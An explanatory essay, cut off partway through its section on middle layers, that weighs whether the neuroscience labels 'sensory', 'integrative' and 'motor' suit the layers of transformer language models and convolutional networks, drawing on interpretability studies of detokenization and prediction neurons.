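# Neuroscience terms for neural network layers: when "sensory", "integrative" and "motor" fit, and when they mislead

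## What "sensory", "integrative" and "motor" mean in a brain and in a network

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which divides a language model into "sensory" layers near the input, "workspace" layers in the middle and "motor" layers near the output. The workspace layers begin about a third of the way through the model and end shortly before the output.

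All three words come from the study of brains. Sensory tissue handles signals from the eyes, ears, skin and other sense organs. Motor tissue drives muscles. Integrative tissue, which neuroscientists more often call association tissue, lies between them and combines signals of several kinds. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of neural networks, use the same words for parts of software that has neither sense organs nor muscles. This usage predates the 2026 paper. Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, listed "sensory processing" among the terms that AI has taken from brain science, meaning the way early layers analyse input data. AI's wider borrowing from brain science goes back to 1943. *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) recounts how Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts that year described the brain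 cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and so sketched the first artificial neural network.

Whether the words fit depends on what a researcher means by them. Someone who calls a layer "sensory" may mean only that it is near the input. They may also mean that it relates to the rest of the network as the visual cortex relates to the rest of the brain, which is a much stronger claim and needs different evidence.

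### How information passes through a network

A neural network is a long calculation that runs in a fixed sequence of steps, called layers. Its adjustable numbers, called weights, get their values from training on examples.

Almost all current language models are transformers. Suppose one receives the text "The capital of France is". A small program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that has thousands of entries in a large model. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Five tokens give five streams.

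Within a layer, attention heads carry information between positions. Each head multiplies the stream vectors by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every position. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The weight that position i gives to position j is proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d), where d is the length of the key vector, and the weights sum to one. The head adds up the values in those proportions. A head working at "is" can fetch information about "France" in this way. Next comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position by itself: it expands the vector, passes every entry through a simple nonlinear function and compresses the result again. Write h for the stream vector at one position and ignore some rescaling, and a layer does this:

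h ← h + attention(h at this position and earlier ones)

h ← h + MLP(h)

After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns h into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another function turns the scores into probabilities. "Paris" should have one of the highest probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

The plus signs matter for the brain comparison because they mean that each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it. Whatever layer 1 wrote may still be there for layer 40 to read, so a late layer in a transformer has something close to direct access to the input. Calling a layer "late" therefore means less than it would in a chain where each stage receives only the output of the stage before it.

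A plain convolutional network, the older design for images, is closer to such a chain. Its input is a grid of pixel values. The first layer slides small filters across the grid, each covering perhaps three pixels by three, and records how strongly every patch matches every filter. The next layer does the same to those records. Pooling steps in between shrink the grid, for example by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so that a unit further along depends on a larger patch of the original picture. The final layers combine everything into one score per category, such as "cat" or "truck". (Many later convolutional networks add shortcuts between layers that work much like the residual stream.)

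In both designs, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones during a single pass, so nothing layer 40 computes can reach layer 3. The exception is that a language model takes the last token it produced as input to the next pass.

### What neuroscientists ask of brain tissue

Neuroscientists use five kinds of evidence to classify a piece of cortex (the folded outer sheet of the brain) as sensory, association or motor. The table gives the textbook pattern for the primary visual cortex (sensory), the parietal and prefrontal cortex (association), and the primary motor cortex (motor).

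| Evidence | Sensory | Association | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Signals arrive from the retina through a single relay in the thalamus | Much of the input comes from other cortical areas, often ones serving different senses | Axons run down to the spinal cord and reach the cells that drive muscles |
| Tuning | Cells fire for an edge at a certain angle in a certain part of the view | Cells fire for combinations, such as a stimulus together with the current task | Cells fire with the direction or force of a movement |
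| Timing | Activity starts some tens of milliseconds after a flash | Activity starts later and can outlast the stimulus | Activity starts before the movement, by up to a tenth of a second or so |
| Stimulation | A weak current makes a person see a spot of light | A weak current often has no obvious effect | A weak current makes a muscle on the opposite side of the body twitch |
| Lesion | Damage leaves a blind patch in the opposite half of the view | Damage can spare sight and strength but impair planning, or attention to one side of space | Damage leaves weakness or paralysis on the opposite side |

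The case for a label is strong when the rows agree, but they don't always. The part of the cortex that receives touch also sends axons to the spinal cord, and cells in the motor cortex respond when somebody else moves the limb. So even in a brain, the words describe a region's main role, not its only one. For a long time, "association" cortex mostly meant cortex that was neither clearly sensory nor clearly motor. "Integrative" is a stricter term, because it means that signals of different kinds meet in the tissue and that the response to the combination differs from the response to either alone. In the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, a flash and a sound together can make a cell respond much more strongly than either does alone.

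Each row has a rough counterpart in a network. Wiring corresponds to the architecture. To study tuning, researchers look at which inputs activate a unit, or fit a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. The counterpart of stimulation is adding a vector to the residual stream, and the counterpart of a lesion is ablation, which removes or replaces the activity of part of the network. Timing corresponds to the order of the layers.

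Two of these rows, wiring and timing, provide strong evidence about a brain but very little about what a network has learned. Anatomists had to discover that the retina projects to the visual cortex by way of the thalamus, and physiologists had to measure that visual cortex responds before prefrontal cortex does. In a network, an engineer decided the wiring and timing before training began.

The term "integrative" has a similar problem. A transformer's attention heads mix information from several positions in every layer, including the first. If mixing were enough to make a layer integrative, every layer would be integrative, and the term would not distinguish the middle layers from the others.

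### A network layer is not a cortical layer

The word "layer" can also cause confusion, because the cortex has layers too. The cortex is a sheet a few millimetres thick, and across most of it anatomists distinguish six layers, or laminae, by their cell types and connections. These layers are numbered from the surface inward, not in order of processing. Signals from the thalamus arrive largely in layer 4, pass up to layers 2 and 3, and then go down to layer 5, which sends output to regions below the cortex.

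In the cortex, "sensory" and "motor" describe areas, not layers. Each area is a patch of the cortical sheet that contains the whole stack of layers. The visual and motor cortex both have a layer 5, for example, though layer 4 is thin in the motor cortex.

König and Negrello (2026), in *The neuroscience of transformers*, add that the laminae differ in cell types, biophysical properties, and input and output connections, yet cells at different depths of one column can respond to quite similar stimuli. Network layers, by contrast, usually consist of identical units, and any difference in what the layers do comes from the learned weights.

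Most comparisons deal with the mismatch by likening a whole cortical area to one network layer, which ignores the laminae. König and Negrello instead propose, as a structured hypothesis, that a token corresponds to a cortical column, a narrow cylinder of tissue running through all six laminae. In their scheme, the embedding corresponds to input from the thalamus, the values in attention to the path from lamina 4 to laminae 2 and 3, and the queries to long-range feedback arriving in lamina 1. A transformer layer would then resemble the circuit inside a column, which exists in both visual and motor cortex, so the question of which layers are sensory would become a question about how these modules are stacked.

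They also list differences that a reader must overlook for the comparison to work. A transformer's pass is feedforward, whereas cortical columns are strongly recurrent, with activity looping back within the column and arriving from higher areas while the first response is still going on. The input embedding dominates the early state of a transformer, but thalamic input may account for only 10 to 15 percent of the synapses on the cells that receive it. Unlike the first layer of a language model, even the most sensory tissue in the cortex gets most of its connections from elsewhere in the cortex.

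### Four claims in one word

A researcher who calls layer 2 of a twelve-layer, text-only language model "sensory" might be making any of four claims.

The position claim is that layer 2 lies near the input. We can check this by counting layers, without running an experiment. It was already true before training, when the weights were random and the model produced gibberish.

The content claim is that certain information can be read from the layer's activity. For a sensory layer, this would be information about the raw input, such as which token is present. The researcher trains a probe on the residual stream after layer 2 and finds that it identifies the current token almost perfectly on new text. But the same probe may do nearly as well after layer 6, because the stream carries its early contents along, and then token identity does not distinguish layer 2 from its neighbours. The probe may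 also do well in a network with random weights, because random embeddings still give every token its own vector and a probe can learn to tell these vectors apart. This is why the untrained control matters. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, ask that a proposed mechanism's predictions at least differ from those one would make for an untrained model. Even a successful probe does not show whether the network uses the information.

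The causal claim is that changing layer 2 changes a particular behavior and leaves others alone. To test it, our researcher ablates the layer and gives the model two tasks, spotting misspelled words and naming capitals. If only the spelling score collapses, the result supports the claim. If both scores collapse, the model needs layer 2 in general, not for spelling in particular. A collapse in spelling alone is hard to get from an early layer, because a model that cannot tell which word it has received cannot name the capital of France either. By contrast, a person with damage to the visual cortex can no longer read the question but can answer it when somebody reads it aloud. The lesion is informative because the question can still reach the brain through hearing.

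The information found in a layer is also not always a reliable guide to the layer's causal role. Vilas and colleagues cite work by Peter Hase and others on how language models recall facts. Researchers had located factual information in the MLPs of the middle layers, but intervening there turned out not to be a reliable way to change it.

The organization claim is that the parts of the network stand in the same relations as the corresponding parts of a brain. Layer 2 alone can't establish this; one would have to show, for example, separate channels for different kinds of input that meet only later, signals returning from later stages to earlier ones, or something like the map in the visual cortex, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. The twelve-layer model has one kind of input, and no signals return to earlier layers within a pass. The same word therefore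 covers a position claim about layer 2 that is true by construction and an organization claim that, at least on these points, is false by construction.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that the first layer can encode only the identity of the current token and that the last must encode the prediction of the next one, so the two ends of its scheme follow in part from the architecture. Experiments were needed to find where the boundaries lie and what happens between them. The paper also disclaims most of the claim about organization. It finds no obviously separable input processors, and the information sharing it describes happens within one feedforward pass, without recurrent loops. Readers who see only the labels "sensory", "workspace" and "motor" will miss these qualifications.

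Vilas and colleagues think the gap between the causal claim and the organization claim is a general weakness of the field. They point out that in the philosophy of science, a mechanism consists of parts, their activities, and the organization that makes them produce the phenomenon together. Many interpretability researchers stop once they have found a part with a causal effect, without explaining what the part does or what it passes on to which other part. It is easy to use a term borrowed from neuroscience in place of that explanation.

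### Warnings about borrowed terms

The computer scientist Drew McDermott described this problem in 1976, in a passage that Mitchell (2021) quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. AI programmers of the time liked to give parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics and said that a researcher who uses one is, until proven innocent, "merely begging the question". He said the researcher should instead call the main loop "G0034" and see whether they can convince anybody that it implements some part of understanding.

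McDermott had a second version of the test for programs that stored knowledge as links between labelled nodes. Such a program would store *happiness is a state of mind* as a link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. *Truly Part of You*, an essay that discusses this example, gives his advice to rename STATE-OF-MIND as G1073 and see whether you still admire the system. The program runs exactly as before, and the new name removes only the meaning that the English words led the reader to supply.

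The test works well on layers. If we rename the three regions G1, G2 and G3, the claim "a probe reads the current token from G1" survives, and so does "ablating G2 lowers the score on this task and not on that one". "G1 perceives the text, so that G2 can think about it" does not survive unless somebody says what measurement would count as perceiving. The expectation that G1 contains specialized machinery like an eye's also fails, even if nobody has stated it. McDermott's rule lets the researcher restore the old name after showing that the part does the job.

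Even if everyone in the field knows the words are shorthand, Mitchell argues, they still mislead the public and journalists, and can shape how experts think about their own systems without their noticing. She grants that engineers at IBM did not believe their question-answering program Watson could read as people do. She does not measure the effect on experts, so it remains plausible but unproven.

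The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) sets McDermott's point beside a related one that Philip Agre, an AI researcher who became a critic of the field, made in the 1990s. Agre wrote that the practical purpose of AI is to build systems "whose operation can be narrated using intentional vocabulary". He did not think this was deception, but he thought the vague vocabulary kept designers from conceiving of alternatives to the schemes they already had. The same worry applies here, because almost any sequence of steps can be described as sensing, thinking and acting. A researcher who has that description in mind may not look for a fourth region, or for a division that runs across the layers instead of between them. A more recent post, *Are Recent Generative AI Models 'Thinking' Thanks to 'Brain-Inspired' Design Choices?* (2026), applies a modern version of the renaming test by asking whether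 a study of "planning" in a "reasoning model" would sound as rigorous if the model were called a "long-generated-context-augmented next-word predictor".

Floridi and Nobre, a philosopher and a neuroscientist, examine how AI and the sciences of brain and mind borrow terms from each other. A new discipline lacks words for its own phenomena, so it takes them from neighbouring fields, and the borrowed words keep some of their old associations. AI took "learning", "memory", "attention" and "neuron" from the sciences of brain and mind, which took "encoding", "channel", "circuit", "filtering" and "information processing" from computing and engineering. Their main example is "attention", which in psychology covers the processes that give priority to signals relevant to what a person or animal is doing. In a transformer, it is the weighted sum described above. Floridi and Nobre judge the similarities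 between the two superficial and negligible.

That verdict on attention is too harsh, since both kinds of attention weight some signals over others, and König and Negrello base a whole research proposal on the likeness. But borrowing terms in both directions can mislead anyone comparing networks with brains. If neuroscientists describe the visual cortex as a circuit that encodes features, and interpretability researchers describe early layers in the same terms, part of the resemblance comes from the shared vocabulary rather than from measurements.

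Floridi and Nobre do not expect reform, but they end with a hopeful example, horsepower. James Watt wanted to sell steam engines to people who owned horses. He estimated that a mine horse could lift about 33,000 pounds by one foot in a minute, and he made that rate, 550 foot-pounds per second, his unit of power. Nobody now takes the word "horsepower" literally. It seems relevant that Watt defined it as a number, so engineers who disagree about an engine's horsepower can measure it. Researchers do not yet have a comparable way to settle whether layer 2 is sensory.

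### The case for borrowing

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that interpretability researchers can still learn from neuroscience, because neuroscientists have spent decades studying how many small parts give rise to behavior and have developed frameworks and methods for doing so. The main framework is the neuroscientist David Marr's division of an explanation into three levels. The computational level describes what the system does, the algorithmic level describes the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level describes which physical parts carry out the steps. For example, a cash register adds numbers. It may do so in decimal notation, starting from the last digit and carrying, and the parts that perform these steps may be cogs or silicon.

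"Sensory" is an odd name for a layer because it describes what the layer is for, which belongs to Marr's computational level, while the evidence is usually about implementation, such as which activations appear at a given depth. He et al. recommend that every study state which level its main claim addresses, and they observe that interpretability work has concentrated on implementation and rather neglected the computational level.

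Methods borrowed from the study of human vision have also produced results that don't depend on a brain analogy. He and colleagues describe an experiment inspired by psychophysics, the study of perception through tightly controlled and often unnatural stimuli. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and others gave convolutional networks pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The networks relied more on texture than on shape, a weakness specific to them. The researchers then devised a training method that reduced this bias, and later work traced the bias to the training data rather than the architecture.

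Tools made for brains can fail on computers. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard tools of neuroscience, including lesions, to a simple microprocessor and came away with little understanding of it. The blog post *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, written by a neuroscientist, suggests that trained networks are a better subject. Engineers design a chip in separate levels, so the transistors have no particular relation to a game running on them. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, in small steps, according to how well the whole network performs. The neuroscientist guesses that this ties the internal parts more closely to the input and the behavior, as development and learning do in a brain. Researchers have found many interpretable units in language models and can steer behavior by changing them, which fits this guess.

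Interpretability research can also repeat neuroscience's mistakes. Vilas and colleagues recall that researchers knew for a long time which brain circuits take part in speech processing, but understood them better only after someone proposed the computational steps that speech perception requires. Large projects to map the brain's wiring, based on the hope that enough detail would reveal function, disappointed many of their supporters. From this history, Vilas and colleagues draw the idea of a severe test for interpretability, which a method passes only if it would be likely to reveal the absence of a proposed mechanism. A method that finds "sensory" layers at the start of every network, including random ones, fails this test.

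He and colleagues caution that when nobody has characterized a model's behavior well, researchers tend to assume that it behaves as a human would, which makes the real mechanism harder to find. They advise researchers to study the behavior first, by careful experiment and observation, and then look for the mechanism. An analogy with the brain can still suggest hypotheses, provided that somebody tests them. For example, global workspace theory predicts an abrupt commitment to one reading of an ambiguous input, and Anthropic's researchers could look for one. The label "sensory" could also suggest a testable prediction. In a model that takes both pictures and text, some damage to early layers should impair the handling of pictures but not text, while other damage should do the reverse.

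## Sensory and motor: the first and last layers

Much of the current picture of a language model's two ends comes from a paper about something else. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, set out to make the neurons of a transformer easier to interpret. A neuron in this sense is one entry of the expanded vector inside an MLP. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the Anthropic team replaced the usual nonlinear function with one that lets large entries suppress small ones:

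SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns a vector into positive weights that sum to one, with most of the weight on the largest entries. SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). Some of the authors then rated neurons without knowing which model they came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron, reading about 20 snippets of text on which it fired strongly. In models of up to 40 layers, they found a single plausible explanation for about 60 percent of the neurons with SoLU, compared with about 35 percent without it.

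Once they could interpret more of the neurons, they noticed that the kind of neuron changed with depth. In models of 16 to 64 layers, many early neurons responded to words that the tokenizer had split. One fired on "ing" as the end of "Trend|ing". Three others fired on the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. Some late neurons did roughly the reverse, raising the score of the next piece of a word. One in the last layer fired on "st" and raised the score of "rag", as in "st|rag|glers", and another fired on "n" and raised the score of "app", as in "nappies". Neurons in the middle layers responded to more abstract things, such as numbers that count people.

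In 2022, Elhage and colleagues named the two roles "de-tokenization" and "re-tokenization". These names describe something done to text, which other researchers can check. Anthropic's 2026 paper applied the labels "sensory" and "motor" to a similar division. Elhage and colleagues called their layout "very preliminary", and after publication they grew more pessimistic about the rating method, because a neuron that looks consistent when it fires strongly may respond to many other things when it fires weakly.

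### Edges in pictures, words in text

"Sensory" fits image networks best. After training, the first layer of a convolutional network usually contains filters that respond to edges at particular angles, much as cells in the primary visual cortex do. *Language Model Features*, a researcher's web page, describes how early layers respond most to simple patterns and repeated shapes, and deeper layers to specific objects or scenes. An untrained network with random weights has random filters in its first layer, so the edge filters come from training.

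The resemblance between the first layer and the visual cortex is weaker evidence that the network is organized like a brain. Elhage and colleagues note that sparse coding, a method from theoretical neuroscience that describes each image with as few active elements as possible, also produces edge-like filters. This method needs no stack of layers. Part of the resemblance must therefore come from the pictures, which are full of edges that any code using few active elements will pick out.

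The closest candidate for an edge filter in language models is the neuron that joins pieces of text. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for such neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 21 compound words whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "social security" and "prime factors". They trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers limited to k neurons, to distinguish each compound from word pairs that shared just one of its words. With k = 1, the probe must make this distinction using a single neuron.

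The researchers found many neurons that seemed to respond almost perfectly to a single phrase. They then ran the same neurons over a much larger body of text, and the neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Combinations of neurons did distinguish phrases. When the researchers added up the activity of three neurons that all responded to "social security", the sum separated that phrase almost perfectly from everything else they observed, because the other phrases that activated each neuron were mostly different. So the early layers do carry information about which phrase is present, but it would be wrong to label one of these neurons the "social security" neuron.

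Other work supports the general picture. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) examined the MLP neurons of OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters and found some that respond to particular n-grams (short runs of tokens). *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) collects further cases, including neurons for "Libert|arian" and a study in which early layers assembled names like "Beats Music" from their tokens.

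The most detailed account so far is *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), which traces how twelve models begin joining tokens into words in English text. In Layer 1, a few attention heads first carry a weak signal from the preceding token to the last token of the word, and the MLP then combines this signal with the last token's embedding. Words of two to six tokens follow the same pattern, with any middle tokens relaying the signal. Activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes, showed that the joining was concentrated in the first 6 to 30 percent of the layers. The exact depth depended on how the model encodes token positions, not on its size.

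They also fitted a single direction in the early activity that predicts whether the model will have assembled the word correctly by its final layer. The prediction scored 0.94 on isolated words and 0.97 on natural text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study shows much more than a successful probe would, because it identifies the steps, the parts that carry them out and a consequence much later in the network.

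The layer nearest the input does not always join tokens. In Pythia models, attention and the MLP run in parallel within each layer, so the first MLP receives only the current token and cannot join it to others. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) regard the first layer more as an extension of the embedding than as a normal layer. They propose four stages of inference, and place the first, in which tokens are joined, just after this layer.

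A deeper problem with calling any of this sensory is that a language model's input is already made of symbols. The retina turns light into nerve signals, and the visual cortex has to get from a noisy, continuous pattern to edges and surfaces. A language model instead receives words that people invented and a tokenizer has already split up. The tokenizer can split a word for trivial reasons. Gurnee and Nanda's team point out that "Harvard" is one token after a space but "Har" and "vard" without one. Much of what the early layers do is rejoin words split in this way, and a different tokenizer would give them different splits to rejoin. People join letters into words using an area of the temporal lobe well beyond the primary visual cortex. If detokenization has a counterpart in the brain, it is probably closer to that area than to those neuroscientists would call sensory.

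### How far back the early layers look

A cell in the primary visual cortex responds to a small patch of the visual field. Early layers of a convolutional network are local in the same way because their filters are small. By analogy, an early transformer layer might use only the last few tokens, but attention has no such built-in limit, so the layer would have to learn this locality during training.

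The interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested this in its *Fact Finding* posts (2023). They ran a model on passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and recorded the residual stream at a token after every layer. Then they cut each passage down to its last five or ten tokens and ran it again. They compared the two streams using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. All the streams have a large component in common, so they subtracted the average stream first. If the early layers ignored distant text, the similarity would be close to 1 in those layers and fall in later ones.

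The similarity between the two streams was clearly higher in the early layers, but it did not reach 1, even with ten tokens. It fell gradually over about the first ten layers and then levelled off. The team called this a "soft specialisation" and suggests squaring the similarity to interpret it. A similarity of 0.9 means that the two streams share about 81 percent of their content, so even a high value leaves room for a good deal of information from further back.

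The early layers were using nearby text, not just the current token. Each layer adds only a little to the stream, so the two versions could have looked alike early on simply because the current token dominates both. To test this, the team cut the passage down to the current token alone. The similarity was then much lower than with five tokens, even straight after the first layer.

Lad and colleagues found the same tendency with a different method. They measured the share of attention that goes to the previous five positions, and it was larger in the early layers than in the later ones.

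Some early processing depends on distant text, which matters for the label "sensory". In the DeepMind test, the model's representations of word fragments hardly changed when the researchers removed the distant text, but those of punctuation marks changed a lot, even after the first layer. The team guesses that the model has to combine a fragment like "vard" with the rest of its word first, while it can start adding information from further back to a comma right away. GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, has an attention head in its first layer that looks for earlier copies of the current token. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports hundreds of neurons in that same layer that respond to high-level properties of the surrounding text. The method approximates the combined output of several attention heads by a linear summary of that text, and finds the neurons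 from the weights and a single sample text. The first layer therefore registers both the last few letters and the general character of the passage, two jobs that are far apart in the visual system.

### Neurons that raise or suppress a token

The evidence for "motor" starts from a simple calculation. When a neuron fires, the MLP adds that neuron's output vector, w, to the residual stream. Multiplying w by the unembedding matrix W gives one number for each token in the vocabulary:

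direct effect on the scores = W w

Each number is the amount by which the neuron raises or lowers that token's score per unit of activity, ignoring normalization. For most neurons, the numbers form an ordinary bell shape. For some, a few tokens lie far out on one side. Researchers call a neuron a prediction neuron if it raises the scores of those outlying tokens, and a suppression neuron if it lowers them.

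In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found many neurons in the late layers that raise or lower the scores of a particular set of tokens. One lowers the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Others change the scores of second-person pronouns or single digits. Suppression neurons, which lower scores, typically come in later layers than prediction neurons, which raise them.

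In the same study, the team tested whether neurons play the same part when training starts from different random weights. They compared neurons across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their starting weights, using 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the most similar neuron in each of the others and subtracted the similarity that a random rotation of the layer would produce. They counted a neuron as universal if its average excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model met this threshold, a little over 1 percent, compared with about 4 percent in the small model.

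What most individual neurons learn therefore depends on the model's starting weights, but a neuron's closest match in another model tended to lie at a similar depth. This is good evidence that a layer's position predicts something about its learned role, though all five models had the same design and training data.

Lad and colleagues counted prediction and suppression neurons layer by layer in 11 models. Prediction neurons appear around the middle, are most frequent at about 85 percent of the depth and then become less common. In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber them. Frequencies vary a lot between model families. In Microsoft's Phi models, nearly 15 percent of the neurons in a layer can be prediction neurons, several times the share in GPT-2 or Pythia.

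These neurons seem to work in groups. In one experiment, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token would be "ing", using the 32 most active neurons of each kind in a balanced set of examples. Groups of neurons predicted this better than any single neuron, and groups of prediction neurons were sometimes more accurate than the model's own average. That last comparison favors the probe, because it answers one yes-or-no question while the model chooses from its whole vocabulary. Like the compound-word experiment, this one shows what information the neurons carry but doesn't test what happens without them.

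The 85 percent figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which starts the "motor" layers at about 92 percent of the depth. That paper uses a method called the J-lens, which identifies the words an activation disposes the model to say. On its division, many prediction neurons would lie in the "workspace". The two groups studied different models, so the figures don't contradict each other, but "motor" refers to different layers depending on whether the researcher counts neurons that promote tokens or looks for the point where the next token starts to dominate the residual stream.

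### Every layer writes to the output

Both labels suggest a route from the sensory end to the motor end, with the output as the last layer's business. The arithmetic of a transformer is different. Write e for the embedding at one position and c₁, c₂ and so on for what each layer adds to the stream, with attention and MLP taken together. For a model with L layers,

scores = W · norm(e + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_L)

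In many current models, norm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and rescales each entry by a learned constant, which one can fold into W. Call the divisor σ. For a given input, σ is just a number that the researcher can measure, and so the score of token t splits exactly into a sum:

score of t = (w_t · e + w_t · c₁ + … + w_t · c_L) / σ

Here w_t is the row of W for token t. The embedding and the first layer each have their own term in this sum, just as the last layer does.

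Suppose a text ends with "Buenos" and the vocabulary has only two tokens, "Aires" and "días". The model has three layers and a stream of two entries. To keep the arithmetic simple, the unembedding takes the score for "Aires" from the first entry and the score for "días" from the second.

| Source | First entry ("Aires") | Second entry ("días") | Effect on the lead of "Aires" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 1 | 0 |
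| Layer 1 | 8 | −1 | +1.8 |
| Layer 2 | 1 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Layer 3 | −3 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Total | 7 | 1 | +1.2 |

The divisor is √((7² + 1²)/2) = 5. The final scores are 7/5 = 1.4 and 1/5 = 0.2, which give "Aires" a probability of about 77 percent. The last column is the difference between the two entries, divided by 5.

In this example, the "sensory" layer produces the answer and the "motor" layer makes it less likely. Both effects are plausible. "Buenos" is strong evidence for "Aires", so a layer with access only to the current token can already make the prediction. Lad and colleagues found that in some models, especially Pythia, predictions become less certain in the final layers, possibly because something there reduces overconfidence.

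The split does not exactly predict the effect of removing a layer. Removing layer 3 changes the stream to (10, 0) and raises the divisor to about 7.1, so the lead grows from 1.2 to only 1.4, or a probability of 80 percent, instead of the 2.0 expected from the table. Removing layer 1 while keeping the other contributions fixed leaves (−1, 2), and the probability of "Aires" drops to 13 percent. In a real model the other contributions would change too, because layers 2 and 3 read what layer 1 wrote. An early layer thus affects the output both directly, through its own term, and indirectly, through later layers, while the last layer affects it only directly.

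Early layers can have a large indirect effect on the output. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up to the 2024 study, ablated the universal neurons one layer at a time at several points in training. The results suggest that those in the early layers are especially important to the final predictions. If "motor" meant "having a large effect on the output", it would therefore apply to the early layers first.

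Individual neurons can also fit both labels. Elhage and colleagues also trained a model with one layer, which is both the first and the last. One of its neurons fires on base64 text, the jumble of letters and digits that computers use to encode files. It also raises the scores of tokens that look like more base64 and lowers those of common English words, so it is sensory by its input and motor by its output. Gurnee and Nanda's team found neurons in Pythia that fire on the punctuation at the end of a sentence and raise the scores of most capitalized tokens. Even the neuron for "stragglers", a standard example of the output end, fires on a particular input token. Every MLP neuron has input weights and output weights, and the label often depends on which a researcher looked at first.

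For a brain to work like this, the visual cortex would need its own nerve fibres to every muscle, alongside those from the motor cortex, and each muscle would contract according to the sum of their signals. The visual cortex has no direct connection to the spinal cord, so its signals have to pass through other areas before they can move a hand. Even the nerve fibres that run from the touch area to the spinal cord mostly end among cells that handle incoming sensation.

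### The motor cortex is not purely motor

The word "motor" is also too simple for the brain's motor cortex, where cells respond even when somebody else moves the limb. Textbooks show the primary motor cortex as a strip with a map of the body on it, running from the foot past the hand to the face. In *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues (2023) found that this map is interrupted between the areas for the foot, hand and mouth by regions that do not belong to any one body part. They called these regions the somato-cognitive action network, and think it links the planning and control of action to movement.

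Sadiq and Waugh (2026), in *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network*, scanned healthy adults during a task that separates the cue to move from the movement. The somato-cognitive action network was 3.4 times as active during the cue as during the movement, which suggests that it is involved more in preparation than in motor output. *A generalized epilepsy network derived from brain abnormalities and deep brain stimulation* maps a network involved in one form of epilepsy. That network matches the in-between regions better than it matches the areas for the leg, hand and mouth, which is some evidence that the boundary between them is real.

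Given this finding, a last layer that also tones down a guess or carries some leftover context isn't ruled out as "motor" for that reason. The wiring is still a problem for the term, because the last layer of a transformer has no privileged route to the scores, as the areas for the foot, hand and mouth do to the muscles.

### What the two words have earned

Both words are correct as position claims, and would be for a network with random weights.

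There is good evidence that the first and last layers represent what the terms "sensory" and "motor" suggest. Early layers in vision networks represent edges, and early layers in language models assemble words from their pieces, but some networks also represent the wider context from the first layer. Late layers contain many neurons tuned to particular next tokens, although such neurons start to appear halfway through the network.

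The causal claim has better support for "motor" than for "sensory". A neuron in the last layer can affect only the scores at its own position, and its weights show which tokens it will raise or lower. If it acts on years and little else, it has the selective effect on behavior that the claim requires. This supports the claim for individual neurons, but not the claim that the last layers alone control the output. There is no equally selective evidence for "sensory". When Lad and colleagues deleted the first layer, the models' predictions became much worse in general. A better test would block the heads that pass a signal from one piece of a word to the next. If the model then failed on words of several tokens but still handled single-token words, that would support a causal claim about the early layers, though the claim would be about detokenizing.

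Neither "sensory" nor "motor" is justified as a claim about how the network is organized. A text-only model has no separate input channels, and its first layer is connected to the output as directly as its last. "Detokenizing layers" and "prediction neurons" describe the findings as well as the anatomical terms do, without wrongly suggesting that the network has a path from eye to muscle.

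## Integrative: the middle layers and the global workspace proposal

Researchers who call the middle layers of a language model "integrative" usually mean that different kinds of input take on a common form there. In 2024 Zhaofeng Wu and others named this idea the semantic hub hypothesis, after a model of the human brain.

In the brain model, separate "spoke" regions of the cortex deal with what a dog looks like, how it sounds and how to say its name, and a hub near the front of the temporal lobe connects them. Much of the evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease that shrinks this part of the brain. Patients gradually lose their knowledge of dogs, and the loss is apparent whether they see a picture, hear a bark or hear the word.

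Wu's team found that a sentence and its translation produce similar activations in a language model's middle layers. They read these activations with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a middle layer as though it were the last one. In models trained mostly on English, this produced English words even when the text was Chinese. They found the same tendency with code, arithmetic, pictures and sound. Interventions based on one kind of input also predictably changed the output for another, which suggests that the model uses the shared representation.

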